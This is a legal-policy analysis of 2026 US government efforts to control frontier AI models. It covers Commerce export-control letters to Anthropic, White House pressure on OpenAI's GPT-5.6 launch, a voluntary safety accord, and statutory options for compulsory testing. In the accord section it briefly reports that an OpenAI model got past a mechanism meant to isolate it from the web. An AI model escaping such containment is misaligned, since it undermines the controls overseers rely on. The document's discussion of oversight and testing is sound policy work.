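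An export can happen under the Act without anything leaving the country. The Act's definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, include releasing "technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer in Texas who shows controlled blueprints to a colleague from India on a work visa has exported them to India under the Act. Citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons.

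The June 12 letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817 of Title 50, on emerging technologies. It requires an interagency process, led by the president and including a public comment period, to identify technologies essential to national security. The Secretary of Commerce then sets controls on the technologies identified, and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required."

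The letter does not appear to have satisfied the first step. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, why it could skip it. Section 4817 ties interim controls to technology already "identified pursuant to" that process (FindLaw). This weakens one defense the government could offer, that interim controls are meant for use before a slow process ends. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so there was no earlier practice to cite.

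The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations. BIS must first find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or support certain weapons work for them. This was the stronger ground because it requires no prior identification or public comment. It also carries a presumption of denial, so a license requirement under it is close to a ban.

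Section 744.22 does not easily support Lutnick's letter, which went far beyond those ten countries and covered, for example, Canadian programmers who do not work for Russian military intelligence. The government would reply that a Russian officer could open an account through a front company in Canada, and that the regulation covers diversion for this reason. Any online service carries that risk. Even so, "specific exports" does not naturally describe every export of a product to every foreigner.

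Lawyers disagreed more about the letter's breadth than about the use of an is-informed letter. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework at least "facially plausible" (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, noted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but he called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Both wrote on June 15 and had to infer the legal basis. Mayer Brown wrote two weeks later, when it had the cited provisions. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these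 grounds.

### Is a model "technology"?

Export law controls commodities, software and technology. The Act defines technology as including information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item." Jet engine blueprints plainly qualify because they help someone build the engine. It is less obvious what item a frontier model is necessary for, and Mayer Brown observed that Lutnick's letter never named one for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

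Rozenshtein separated three things the government might want to control. The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Controlling the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards, but not ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

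The second is the model's output. If a model gives a user working attack code, that code might itself be information necessary to use a controlled cyber tool, and it does cross the border. This theory could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is a poor basis for denying a foreign law firm help with contracts unless the government can show that no filter reliably separates the two. The letter imposed the license requirement on the models themselves and did not rely on their outputs.

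The third is any access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted in practice.

The government could try to avoid the argument about technology by calling a model software. Export controls would then cover sending a copy abroad, but they might not cover releasing the model to a foreign national inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Model weights look more like object code than source code.

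Section 744.22 applies to "any item subject to" the regulations, whether or not the control list mentions it, so the government needed an export but not an entry on the list. One common objection to the letter, that no entry covers access to AI models hosted in the cloud, is therefore weaker. A lawsuit over the directive made that argument, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

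For 17 years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies that providing computing over the internet was generally not an export. Its first advisory opinion on the subject (2009) concerned companies that rent out processing power. According to Learn Export Compliance's summary, the service falls outside the regulations as long as the provider does not send controlled software or technology to the customer. If customers use the service to export something, they are the exporters.

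BIS extended this approach to deemed exports in 2011. In 2014 it considered online stores whose customers use an application "including all its features and functions" without downloading it, and stood by its 2009 view (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). People use Fable 5 in much the same way, sending a prompt to Anthropic's servers and getting an answer back without ever receiving the program. Mayer Brown reported in June 2026 that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website.

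The department's best argument is that a frontier model does more than the services in those opinions. A company that rents out computers supplies only capacity, and the customer decides what to make with it. Anthropic's model writes the answer, so if the answer is attack code, Anthropic's system has produced it and sent it abroad. The three opinions don't clearly cover that situation. But this argument again supports controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter also covered harmless ones.

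Commerce could also argue that access gradually gives away the model through distillation, in which a rival sends it huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that the argument would work. BIS doesn't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it.

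The theory could also backfire, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has made widely available to the public. If letting someone use Fable 5 counts as releasing it, Anthropic could reply that it had already released the model to the public worldwide on June 9, before the letter arrived. That argument would be harder to make for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had always restricted.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. One chamber's vote is modest evidence of what a 2018 law means, since legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt. It carries more weight here because it agrees with BIS's own published position, on which companies had relied for years.

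On an ordinary reading of the law, the department probably had authority to require a license before Anthropic sent the weights abroad, and a reasonable case for controlling certain outputs. That authority probably did not extend to every foreign customer's use of the model.

### Why a court might have let it stand

After *Loper Bright*, a court would normally strike down an agency's order if it rested on a doubtful reading of the law. Export control is different because Congress exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Under section 4821 of the U.S. Code, officials' functions under the 2018 Act "shall not be subject to" the APA's rulemaking procedures or its provisions on judicial review. One of the two exceptions preserves hearings for companies facing civil penalties.

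The exemption removes the usual public comment period, but not the one in section 4817 of the export law itself. It also removes section 558(b), which bars unauthorized sanctions, and the sentence on which Chief Justice Roberts based *Loper Bright*. Commerce still needs a grant of power from Congress, but it is much harder for a company to get a judge to enforce that requirement.

A company can still sue on two grounds. It can claim that the government violated the Constitution. Anthropic had some basis for such a claim, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted on security grounds after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company can also claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to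 a Hail Mary pass. It generally succeeds only if the agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute, so even a judge who thought the bureau had read the word "export" too broadly might have to leave the letter in force.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to cancel the directive. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that it could not recover the ground it was losing in such a fast-moving field. It said it would also seek an order suspending the directive during the case. Anthropic did not join the suit.

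Legion argued that the directive exceeded both the 2018 Act and IEEPA, the emergency powers law from the tariff case, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials," which IEEPA protects from control and which include publications and films. *Harvard Law Review* describes this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. That is true in general, but section 4817 forbids the Secretary to control technology that IEEPA protects. This could give Legion the specific prohibition that an *ultra vires* claim needs. However, it would defeat only one of the letter's two grounds, and nobody knows whether a court would treat a program that writes software like a book.

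The department withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued. No court appears to have ruled on it as of December 5, 2026. The government has a strong incentive to argue that the case is moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer with *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not end a case about the No Fly List just by removing the plaintiff from the list. The government must show that it won't do the same thing again. Lutnick's statement on June 26 that he could "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements would not help it show that.

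### What the institute's tests contributed

The institute, then called CAISI, tested Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute. The only first-hand account comes from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong." CyberScoop also reported that the institute had tested the new safeguards, but attributed this to Anthropic.

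Lutnick did not publicly attribute any role to the institute. The parts of the June 26 letter quoted in Axios and in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* refer to the department's own evaluation of diversion risks and to his determination that "appropriate safeguards are in place." When the controls ended, he posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The institute's results may well have persuaded him, since it is the part of his department that knows how to test a model, but neither he nor Anthropic said so. Anthropic also agreed to closer cooperation on future models, which may have mattered as much.

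If the institute's praise did cover the old safeguards, that is awkward for the government, because those safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent his first letter. An anonymous source close to Anthropic, a party to the dispute, told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is true, passing a voluntary test gave the company no legal protection, since a favorable result from the institute did not bind Lutnick in June. An unfavorable result would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model either.

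### Could the Secretary give these powers to NIST?

NIST and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary might seem able to transfer BIS's export powers to NIST. Courts presume that a department head may delegate work to subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, and a 1950 reorganization plan lets the Secretary of Commerce assign functions to any officer or agency in the department.

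The U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security* section creates the position of head of BIS and says that this official "shall carry out" all of the Secretary's functions under the export control chapter. The Act's list of powers, in the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* section, also refers to telling a company that it needs a license "from the Bureau of Industry and Security." A court could read these provisions as putting BIS in charge and barring the Secretary from choosing NIST instead.

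The government could answer that Lutnick signed the June letters himself, and that if "shall carry out" does not exclude the Secretary, it may not exclude someone the Secretary picks. The president could also try to act directly, because the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* section tells him to rely on the Secretary and other officials, "including through delegations." These arguments are reasonable, but a company that received a license order from NIST would still have an easy first objection in court.

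A safer arrangement would be for NIST to test a model and report to BIS, which would decide whether to require or grant a license. The Commerce Department probably needs no new law for that. NIST would have the same role it had in the refrigerator case.

### The hypothetical rule as an export license

BIS could try to impose much of the hypothetical rule through export licenses. It could require a license before a developer gave any foreign person access to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and grant the license only after the institute had tested the model. The Act lets the Secretary attach "conditions or restrictions" to licenses and require whatever information is necessary to carry out the controls. Because the Act concerns foreign threats, the major questions doctrine might also limit BIS less than it would limit NIST.

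Such a condition would in effect make evaluation compulsory for most large developers, because they have customers abroad and foreign engineers at home. Even a court that rejected control over remote use might accept control over foreign engineers' access to the weights. Export control law is a better route to compulsory testing than anything in NIST's own statutes, and the government could use it to put heavy legal pressure on developers to submit to tests without waiting for Congress.

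It would still not cover a model that an American company sold only to Americans. The Act regulates some things Americans do besides exporting, such as helping foreign intelligence services or working on missiles, but it gives the government no general power over domestic sales. A developer that checked that its customers were American, and kept foreign staff away from the weights, could refuse the test and release the model at home. Anthropic had no time to build such a system in June. A company that expected another letter could have the system ready and keep selling in America under the same order.

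The Act also does not require developers to submit their models for testing. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license but did not order it to submit to an evaluation. The Act allows officials to "inspect" items subject to controls, but treating a test as an inspection raises the same problems as under the Defense Production Act. A license condition requiring testing would bind only developers who wanted the license.

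Developers also had no published criteria to follow. The four House members asked which capabilities had triggered the controls, whether other companies' models shared them and what it would take to lift the restriction. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could answer such questions by publishing a control with technical thresholds, using a category that the regulations reserve for newly controlled items. The Act permits this but doesn't require it before the department sends a letter. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear," according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

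A company has some right to appeal inside the department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals and Judicial Review* lets a company ask the Under Secretary to reconsider a BIS action. This appeal offers little protection against a letter like the one Anthropic received, because the Secretary signed that letter and the Under Secretary works for the Secretary.

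## Can testing be voluntary in law but compulsory in practice?

Testing can be voluntary in law but compulsory in practice, at least for large developers that the government can hurt in other ways. A company may agree to testing that no law requires because it fears what officials could do if it refused. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, and OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. No statute required either step, but both companies had just seen a Commerce Department letter take two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours.

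Federal pressure on companies to accept testing gets around the limits on NIST's powers, because the official who asks for a test doesn't have to be the one who can punish a refusal. The federal government controls AI companies' exports, buys their software and can stop its contractors from using it. How much pressure a company feels to keep a "voluntary" promise depends on which of these powers the government could use against it.

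### What Anthropic agreed to

The Commerce Department lifted the June export controls after Anthropic made several commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

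Anthropic published a longer list, which deals directly with testing. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will give chosen government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. The partners can run their own evaluations alongside Anthropic's engineers before broad release. The company also promised computing power for government testing and early notice of serious jailbreaks.

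Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it described the list as a mixture of that work and new proposals, so Lutnick did not extract all of it. The June controls mainly changed the consequences of stopping. Earlier in the year, Anthropic could have ended its testing agreement and lost little besides goodwill. Ending it now would risk another letter, and Anthropic could again lose every customer.

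The legal force of the promises is doubtful. Neither side has published a contract, and no statute provides a fine for withholding a model from testers. If Anthropic broke its word, the department's remedy would be a new license requirement, which would need a basis in export law. The regulation behind the June letter applies only if there is a risk that certain foreign military intelligence services will get the item. Refusing to share a model with the institute does not show such a risk, although an official could argue that an untested model is more likely to have weaknesses those services would exploit. A letter sent only to punish a broken promise would probably be unlawful, but Congress exempted export decisions from most court review, so Anthropic could not count on a judge to rule against it.

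The settlement also affected people who had no part in it. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some users found the returned model worse at coding and unwilling to answer basic biology questions. An agency would normally have to let those users comment before imposing such a tradeoff by binding rule.

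### GPT-5.6 and a request from the White House

OpenAI's case is a purer example of informal pressure because the government issued no order. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

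OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff about the request on June 24, while Anthropic's two models were still offline. The limited release began two days later with about 20 companies. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after saying the government had given it the go-ahead.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. Altman told staff in a memo quoted by The Decoder that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis." The memo is probably the best guide, since Altman was telling employees what they would have to do, while the public announcement had to reassure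 customers.

Officials influenced the product as well as the launch date. Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government obtained much stronger safeguards or a few minor adjustments.

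The request had no legal force of its own. Both White House offices advise the president and coordinate agencies, and no statute lets either one stop a product launch. OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated," which overstates its legal status. But Lutnick took part in the talks, and he had used his export powers on OpenAI's main rival less than two weeks before Altman spoke to staff. OpenAI said that it disliked the process and did not want it to become the long-term default, but had accepted it as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Ignoring the request would have been a shorter path, which suggests that OpenAI did not feel free to do so.

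There is also evidence that OpenAI had its own reasons. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Developers sometimes stage a release without being asked, and The Information pointed out that Anthropic had done so in April with an earlier Mythos model. OpenAI might well have started with a small group anyway, but it is hard to see why it would have wanted officials to approve each member.

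In practice, OpenAI did roughly what the hypothetical rule would require. It gave the government about a month of previews, then waited another 13 days for permission to sell the model widely.

### The September accord

A public pledge puts less pressure on a company than a private request from an official who can hurt it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it recommends for frontier developers:

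- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

None of these practices requires a company to give the government a model. The outside evaluator could be a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed. It also notes that such controls sometimes fail, as when an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

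Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Ignoring the accord would not in itself break any law. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so it could sue a developer that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. The FTC would be enforcing the developer's own claim. It could not make the developer hire an auditor or stop it from openly withdrawing from the accord.

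Pledges sometimes come before stronger measures. In 2023 the Biden administration collected two rounds of safety commitments from 15 companies. The White House (2023) called the second round "an important bridge to government action," and seven weeks later Biden signed his compulsory reporting order. The 2026 accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalizing self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start."

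Trump also said he might set up a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Without a statute, the board would depend on the companies' consent, as the institute does.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The government can also pressure a developer by refusing to buy from it. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

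The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and not about testing, but it shows how much a developer can lose by refusing the government. Any customer may decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. A supply-chain designation can also make the Pentagon's contractors stop using the product in their military work. If officials treated a refusal to submit to testing the same way, a developer could lose far more than its own federal sales.

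Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers purchases for sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 applies to federal agencies more generally, and Congress required challenges to its use to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The two courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in Northern California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 a divided appeals panel in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both rulings can stand because they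 concern separate designations, but Anthropic needed to win both to be free of the label.

The full appeals court or the Supreme Court can overturn a panel's ruling. If this one survives, officials who cite national security may have considerable freedom to decide which developers to exclude from the military's supply chain.

The main limit on that choice is the government's motive. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a trash hauler who had criticized county officials, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for what they say. The ruling would help a developer that lost contracts for publicly criticizing the government, but one that lost them for quietly refusing a test would have a much weaker claim.

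### When a request becomes an illegal threat

The First Amendment also limits informal pressure by officials. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban a book. The commission sent a distributor at least 35 notices listing titles it considered objectionable for young readers. In the notices, the commission thanked the distributor in advance for its cooperation and usually mentioned its own duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done about the list.

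The distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. Rhode Island argued that the notices were only advice, which anyone could legally ignore. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, even though the commission had no formal power, because people do not lightly disregard an official's thinly veiled threat to prosecute them. The White House offices that approached OpenAI also could not use their lack of formal power as a defense if another official had threatened to act on their behalf.

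The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance programs that the National Rifle Association (NRA) had endorsed. The NRA alleged that she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's she would go easy on the company's legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if proven, would violate the First Amendment, even though some of the insurance was illegal. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not threaten enforcement to suppress its views.

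Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. The evidence of coercion in OpenAI's case is mixed. Lutnick plainly had power over the company, and the timing would have worried any executive. But nobody has published the request or reported that an official threatened OpenAI.

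A bigger problem for OpenAI is that a request for testing may not concern speech. Officials wanted to suppress books in *Bantam Books* and political advocacy in *Vullo*. An official who asks to test a model's hacking skills would say that the test concerns what the product can do, not its maker's opinions. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In the early stages of a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* therefore protect Anthropic's public stand on military uses better than they protect OpenAI's launch schedule.

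Officials have more legal room to bargain hard when no speech is involved. In *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007), a Wyoming ranch owner said that federal land officials had canceled his permits and harassed him for years because he would not give the government a right of way for nothing. The Supreme Court refused to let him seek damages from the officials because it doubted that judges could devise a workable standard for when legitimate pressure becomes too much. A developer that complained of pressure to accept testing would face the same doubt.

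### Why few developers would sue

Even a developer with a good argument might not get a ruling. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can normally review only final agency action, which has to settle someone's legal rights or duties or have other legal consequences. A request that the developer is free to refuse usually does neither, which gives officials a reason to keep requests informal.

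Customers have a different difficulty, which is proving that the government caused their harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over federal pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removals that hurt them. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had to prove that OpenAI would have sold it the model if the White House had said nothing.

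The government also benefits from how slowly courts move. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days, before most courts would have held a hearing. Damages are hard to recover afterward, too. In 2025, after the NRA's case returned to the appeals court in New York, the judges ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Television writers had a similar experience in the 1970s. The head of the FCC, under pressure from Congress over violent programs, privately urged the networks to keep the early evening suitable for families, and they adopted this as a policy in 1975. The writers sued, and in 1976 a federal judge agreed that the FCC had coerced the networks. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 1979 and said the FCC should consider the complaint first. In 1983 the FCC decided its former chairman had done nothing wrong.

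A frontier developer also has reason not to sue, because the same officials will soon review its next model and a lawsuit would not help that review. Altman told his interviewer that he expected the next review to be "much smoother."

### Is this already regulation?

Some observers think the government now effectively regulates frontier models. Neil Chilson, a former FTC official who works at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said companies will have to "perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quoted him ten days before OpenAI's limited release supported his prediction. Customers may add to the pressure. Some people who work with open models told Fortune (2026) that leaving those models out of the White House's testing framework could push buyers toward closed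 ones that look "government-approved."

If this view is right, a new statute would mostly add published rules and safeguards to a power that officials already use. Anthropic asked for something like this after the June controls, writing that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers." The company has an obvious interest in equal treatment, because it lost two products while its rivals kept selling theirs. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also asks for a predictable process, but it questions whether the government should intervene in releases at all and raises the concern that only a small number of models would get through.

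The argument against calling such testing regulation is that it covers only companies that agree to it or that officials single out. The Congressional Research Service warned about developers that stay out, and said a voluntary review could miss risks if officials defined the covered models too narrowly or allowed too little time. It also noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

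Companies in a regulated industry also know roughly what the rules are. Other developers could learn very little from OpenAI's case, because neither side said what the "many changes" were or what would have led to a refusal. They could learn that it is wise to call the White House before a launch. That lesson may prompt some useful testing, but a company with few contacts in Washington still has no way to know whether its model is acceptable.

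The opposing view is a stronger account of testing in general, though Chilson's describes the experience of the largest companies well. Testing is compulsory only if a developer faces a legal penalty for refusing, and no developer is known to have faced one. The government punished Anthropic after a dispute about a jailbreak, and by one anonymous account it had already tested the model with the company's consent. A statute could therefore change existing practice by applying to developers that refuse testing and by requiring officials to act on test results rather than on how well they get along with the company.

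Pressure can also make some developers less willing to cooperate with voluntary testing. A cyber lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate if it thought the government's tests were inaccurate and might lead to drastic action against it. The largest developers may feel they have no choice, but those with less to fear from Washington could decide it is safest to show the government as little as possible.

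The pressure may also not last. In June 2026 officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time, and in September the president told the AI industry to police itself. No law had changed in between, and a future administration could end the reviews.

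## What would a statute have to say to make testing compulsory?

At a minimum, a statute would have to name an agency, define the models it covers, require their developers to submit them for testing, and set a penalty for refusing. It would need several more provisions to survive in court and to be of much use in practice. Congress has already written a similar law for industrial chemicals, and the first version worked badly.

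### How the chemicals law compels testing

Section 4 of the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976; 15 U.S.C. 2603) lets the EPA make companies test the chemicals they sell. Under the original procedure, the agency must find that too little is known to predict a chemical's effects and that testing is necessary to learn more. It must also find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or that companies produce it in substantial quantities and substantial amounts reach people or the environment.

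If the EPA makes these findings, it must require the tests. The companies that make or process the chemical run them at their own expense, using methods that the agency prescribes. The agency must consider the cost of the methods and whether enough laboratories are available. Several companies may appoint one company among them, or an outside laboratory, to do the testing for all of them. A company whose chemical is equivalent to one that others have tested can get an exemption, but for at least five years after the results come in, the EPA can make it pay a fair share of the cost.

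AI developers could seldom share costs in this way, because no two frontier models are equivalent in the way two batches of the same solvent are. The same division of work could apply to AI, with the government designing a test and the company running it, but the hypothetical rule has NIST run the tests.

### Why the 1976 version produced so few tests

In 1991, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* that the EPA had received test results on only 22 chemicals since the Act passed. By 2005, according to GAO, the EPA had issued rules requiring tests of 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals in its inventory. Each rule took two to ten years to finish.

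EPA officials blamed the findings they had to make. To prove that a chemical might be risky, they needed evidence that only testing would produce. Proving exposure was also hard, because they had to estimate how many workers and consumers came into contact with the chemical, how, and for how long. Companies had to tell the EPA about any substantial risk they learned of, but a company had nothing to report if it had never tested its product.

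The Act was somewhat stronger than these numbers suggest, because the prospect of a rule could be enough to produce test data. The EPA formally decided not to require tests of another 250 chemicals, in some cases because companies or other organizations had supplied the data after the agency began the process.

The agency also began negotiating voluntary agreements in 1979, but in 1984 a federal judge in New York ruled that it could not use them in place of the Act's procedure for chemicals that an advisory committee had recommended for testing. For those chemicals, the Act required the EPA either to start a rulemaking or to publish its reasons for not doing so. The agency switched to enforceable consent agreements in 1986 and made them for about 60 chemicals, though it conceded in a legal memo that their basis was "not free from doubt." If Congress made AI testing compulsory without mentioning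 voluntary agreements, a court could similarly stop the institute from relying on the ones it has.

Congress fixed much of this in 2016. The EPA may now require tests by rule, order or consent agreement whenever it needs new information to evaluate a chemical's risks or review a new chemical. It no longer has to show in advance that the chemical may be dangerous. It must publish a statement of need in which it describes the missing information, explains how it used the information it already had, and justifies using an order if it chooses one. It must normally start with cheap screening tests and use the results to decide whether a company has to do more.

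An AI statute could avoid the 1976 problem by requiring tests for any model above a set size or level of measured ability. NIST would then have to show only that a model met the threshold, and would not need evidence of danger before requiring tests. The screening requirement is also worth copying, since NIST could use a few days of automated tests to identify which models need weeks of work by experts.

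### The agency and the models

The statute should name the official who holds the power. If it named only the president, as the Defense Production Act does, one president could delegate the power to NIST and the next could give it to the Pentagon. If it named the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary could take decisions away from NIST's testers. Naming NIST's director would prevent a company from arguing that the order came from the wrong office, as it could if NIST issued an export license, though it would not make the director independent.

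The statute also has to define who counts as a developer. Suppose a company takes a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it a little more on medical records. If the statute counts all the operations used to train the finished model, the company must submit it to NIST, and so must every hobbyist who adapts a large open model. Counting only the new operations would let a developer stay below the threshold by dividing one large training run among subsidiaries. A sensible definition would treat related companies as one and ignore small modifications. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI law set the threshold for modifications at a third of the computing used to train the original model.

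Any number in the statute will become outdated, so the agency needs power to change it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its lawmaking power, but it may leave choices to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court required Congress to make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

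The case concerned payments that telephone companies make into a fund for rural, poor and other customers. The statute set no maximum but told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the program. The justices upheld the statute by six votes to three. They read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, and noted that Congress had specified who should benefit and what kind of service they should get.

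The Court's treatment of changing technology is especially helpful for an AI law. Congress had called the subsidized service an "evolving level" for the FCC to update periodically. The Court rejected the challengers' argument that this let the agency redefine the program as it liked, because the FCC could still pay only for services that were essential, affordable and widely used. Congress could similarly let NIST move a computing threshold, as long as the statute specified which dangerous abilities the threshold was meant to catch.

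The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935, so an AI law with any real standard would probably survive. But according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, all three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* emphasized proportionality, which means a larger power needs more guidance from Congress, and control over the release of every frontier model is a large power. Letting NIST change the threshold "as appropriate" would be unnecessarily risky under both this principle and the major questions doctrine.

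### The duty, the wait and a bad result

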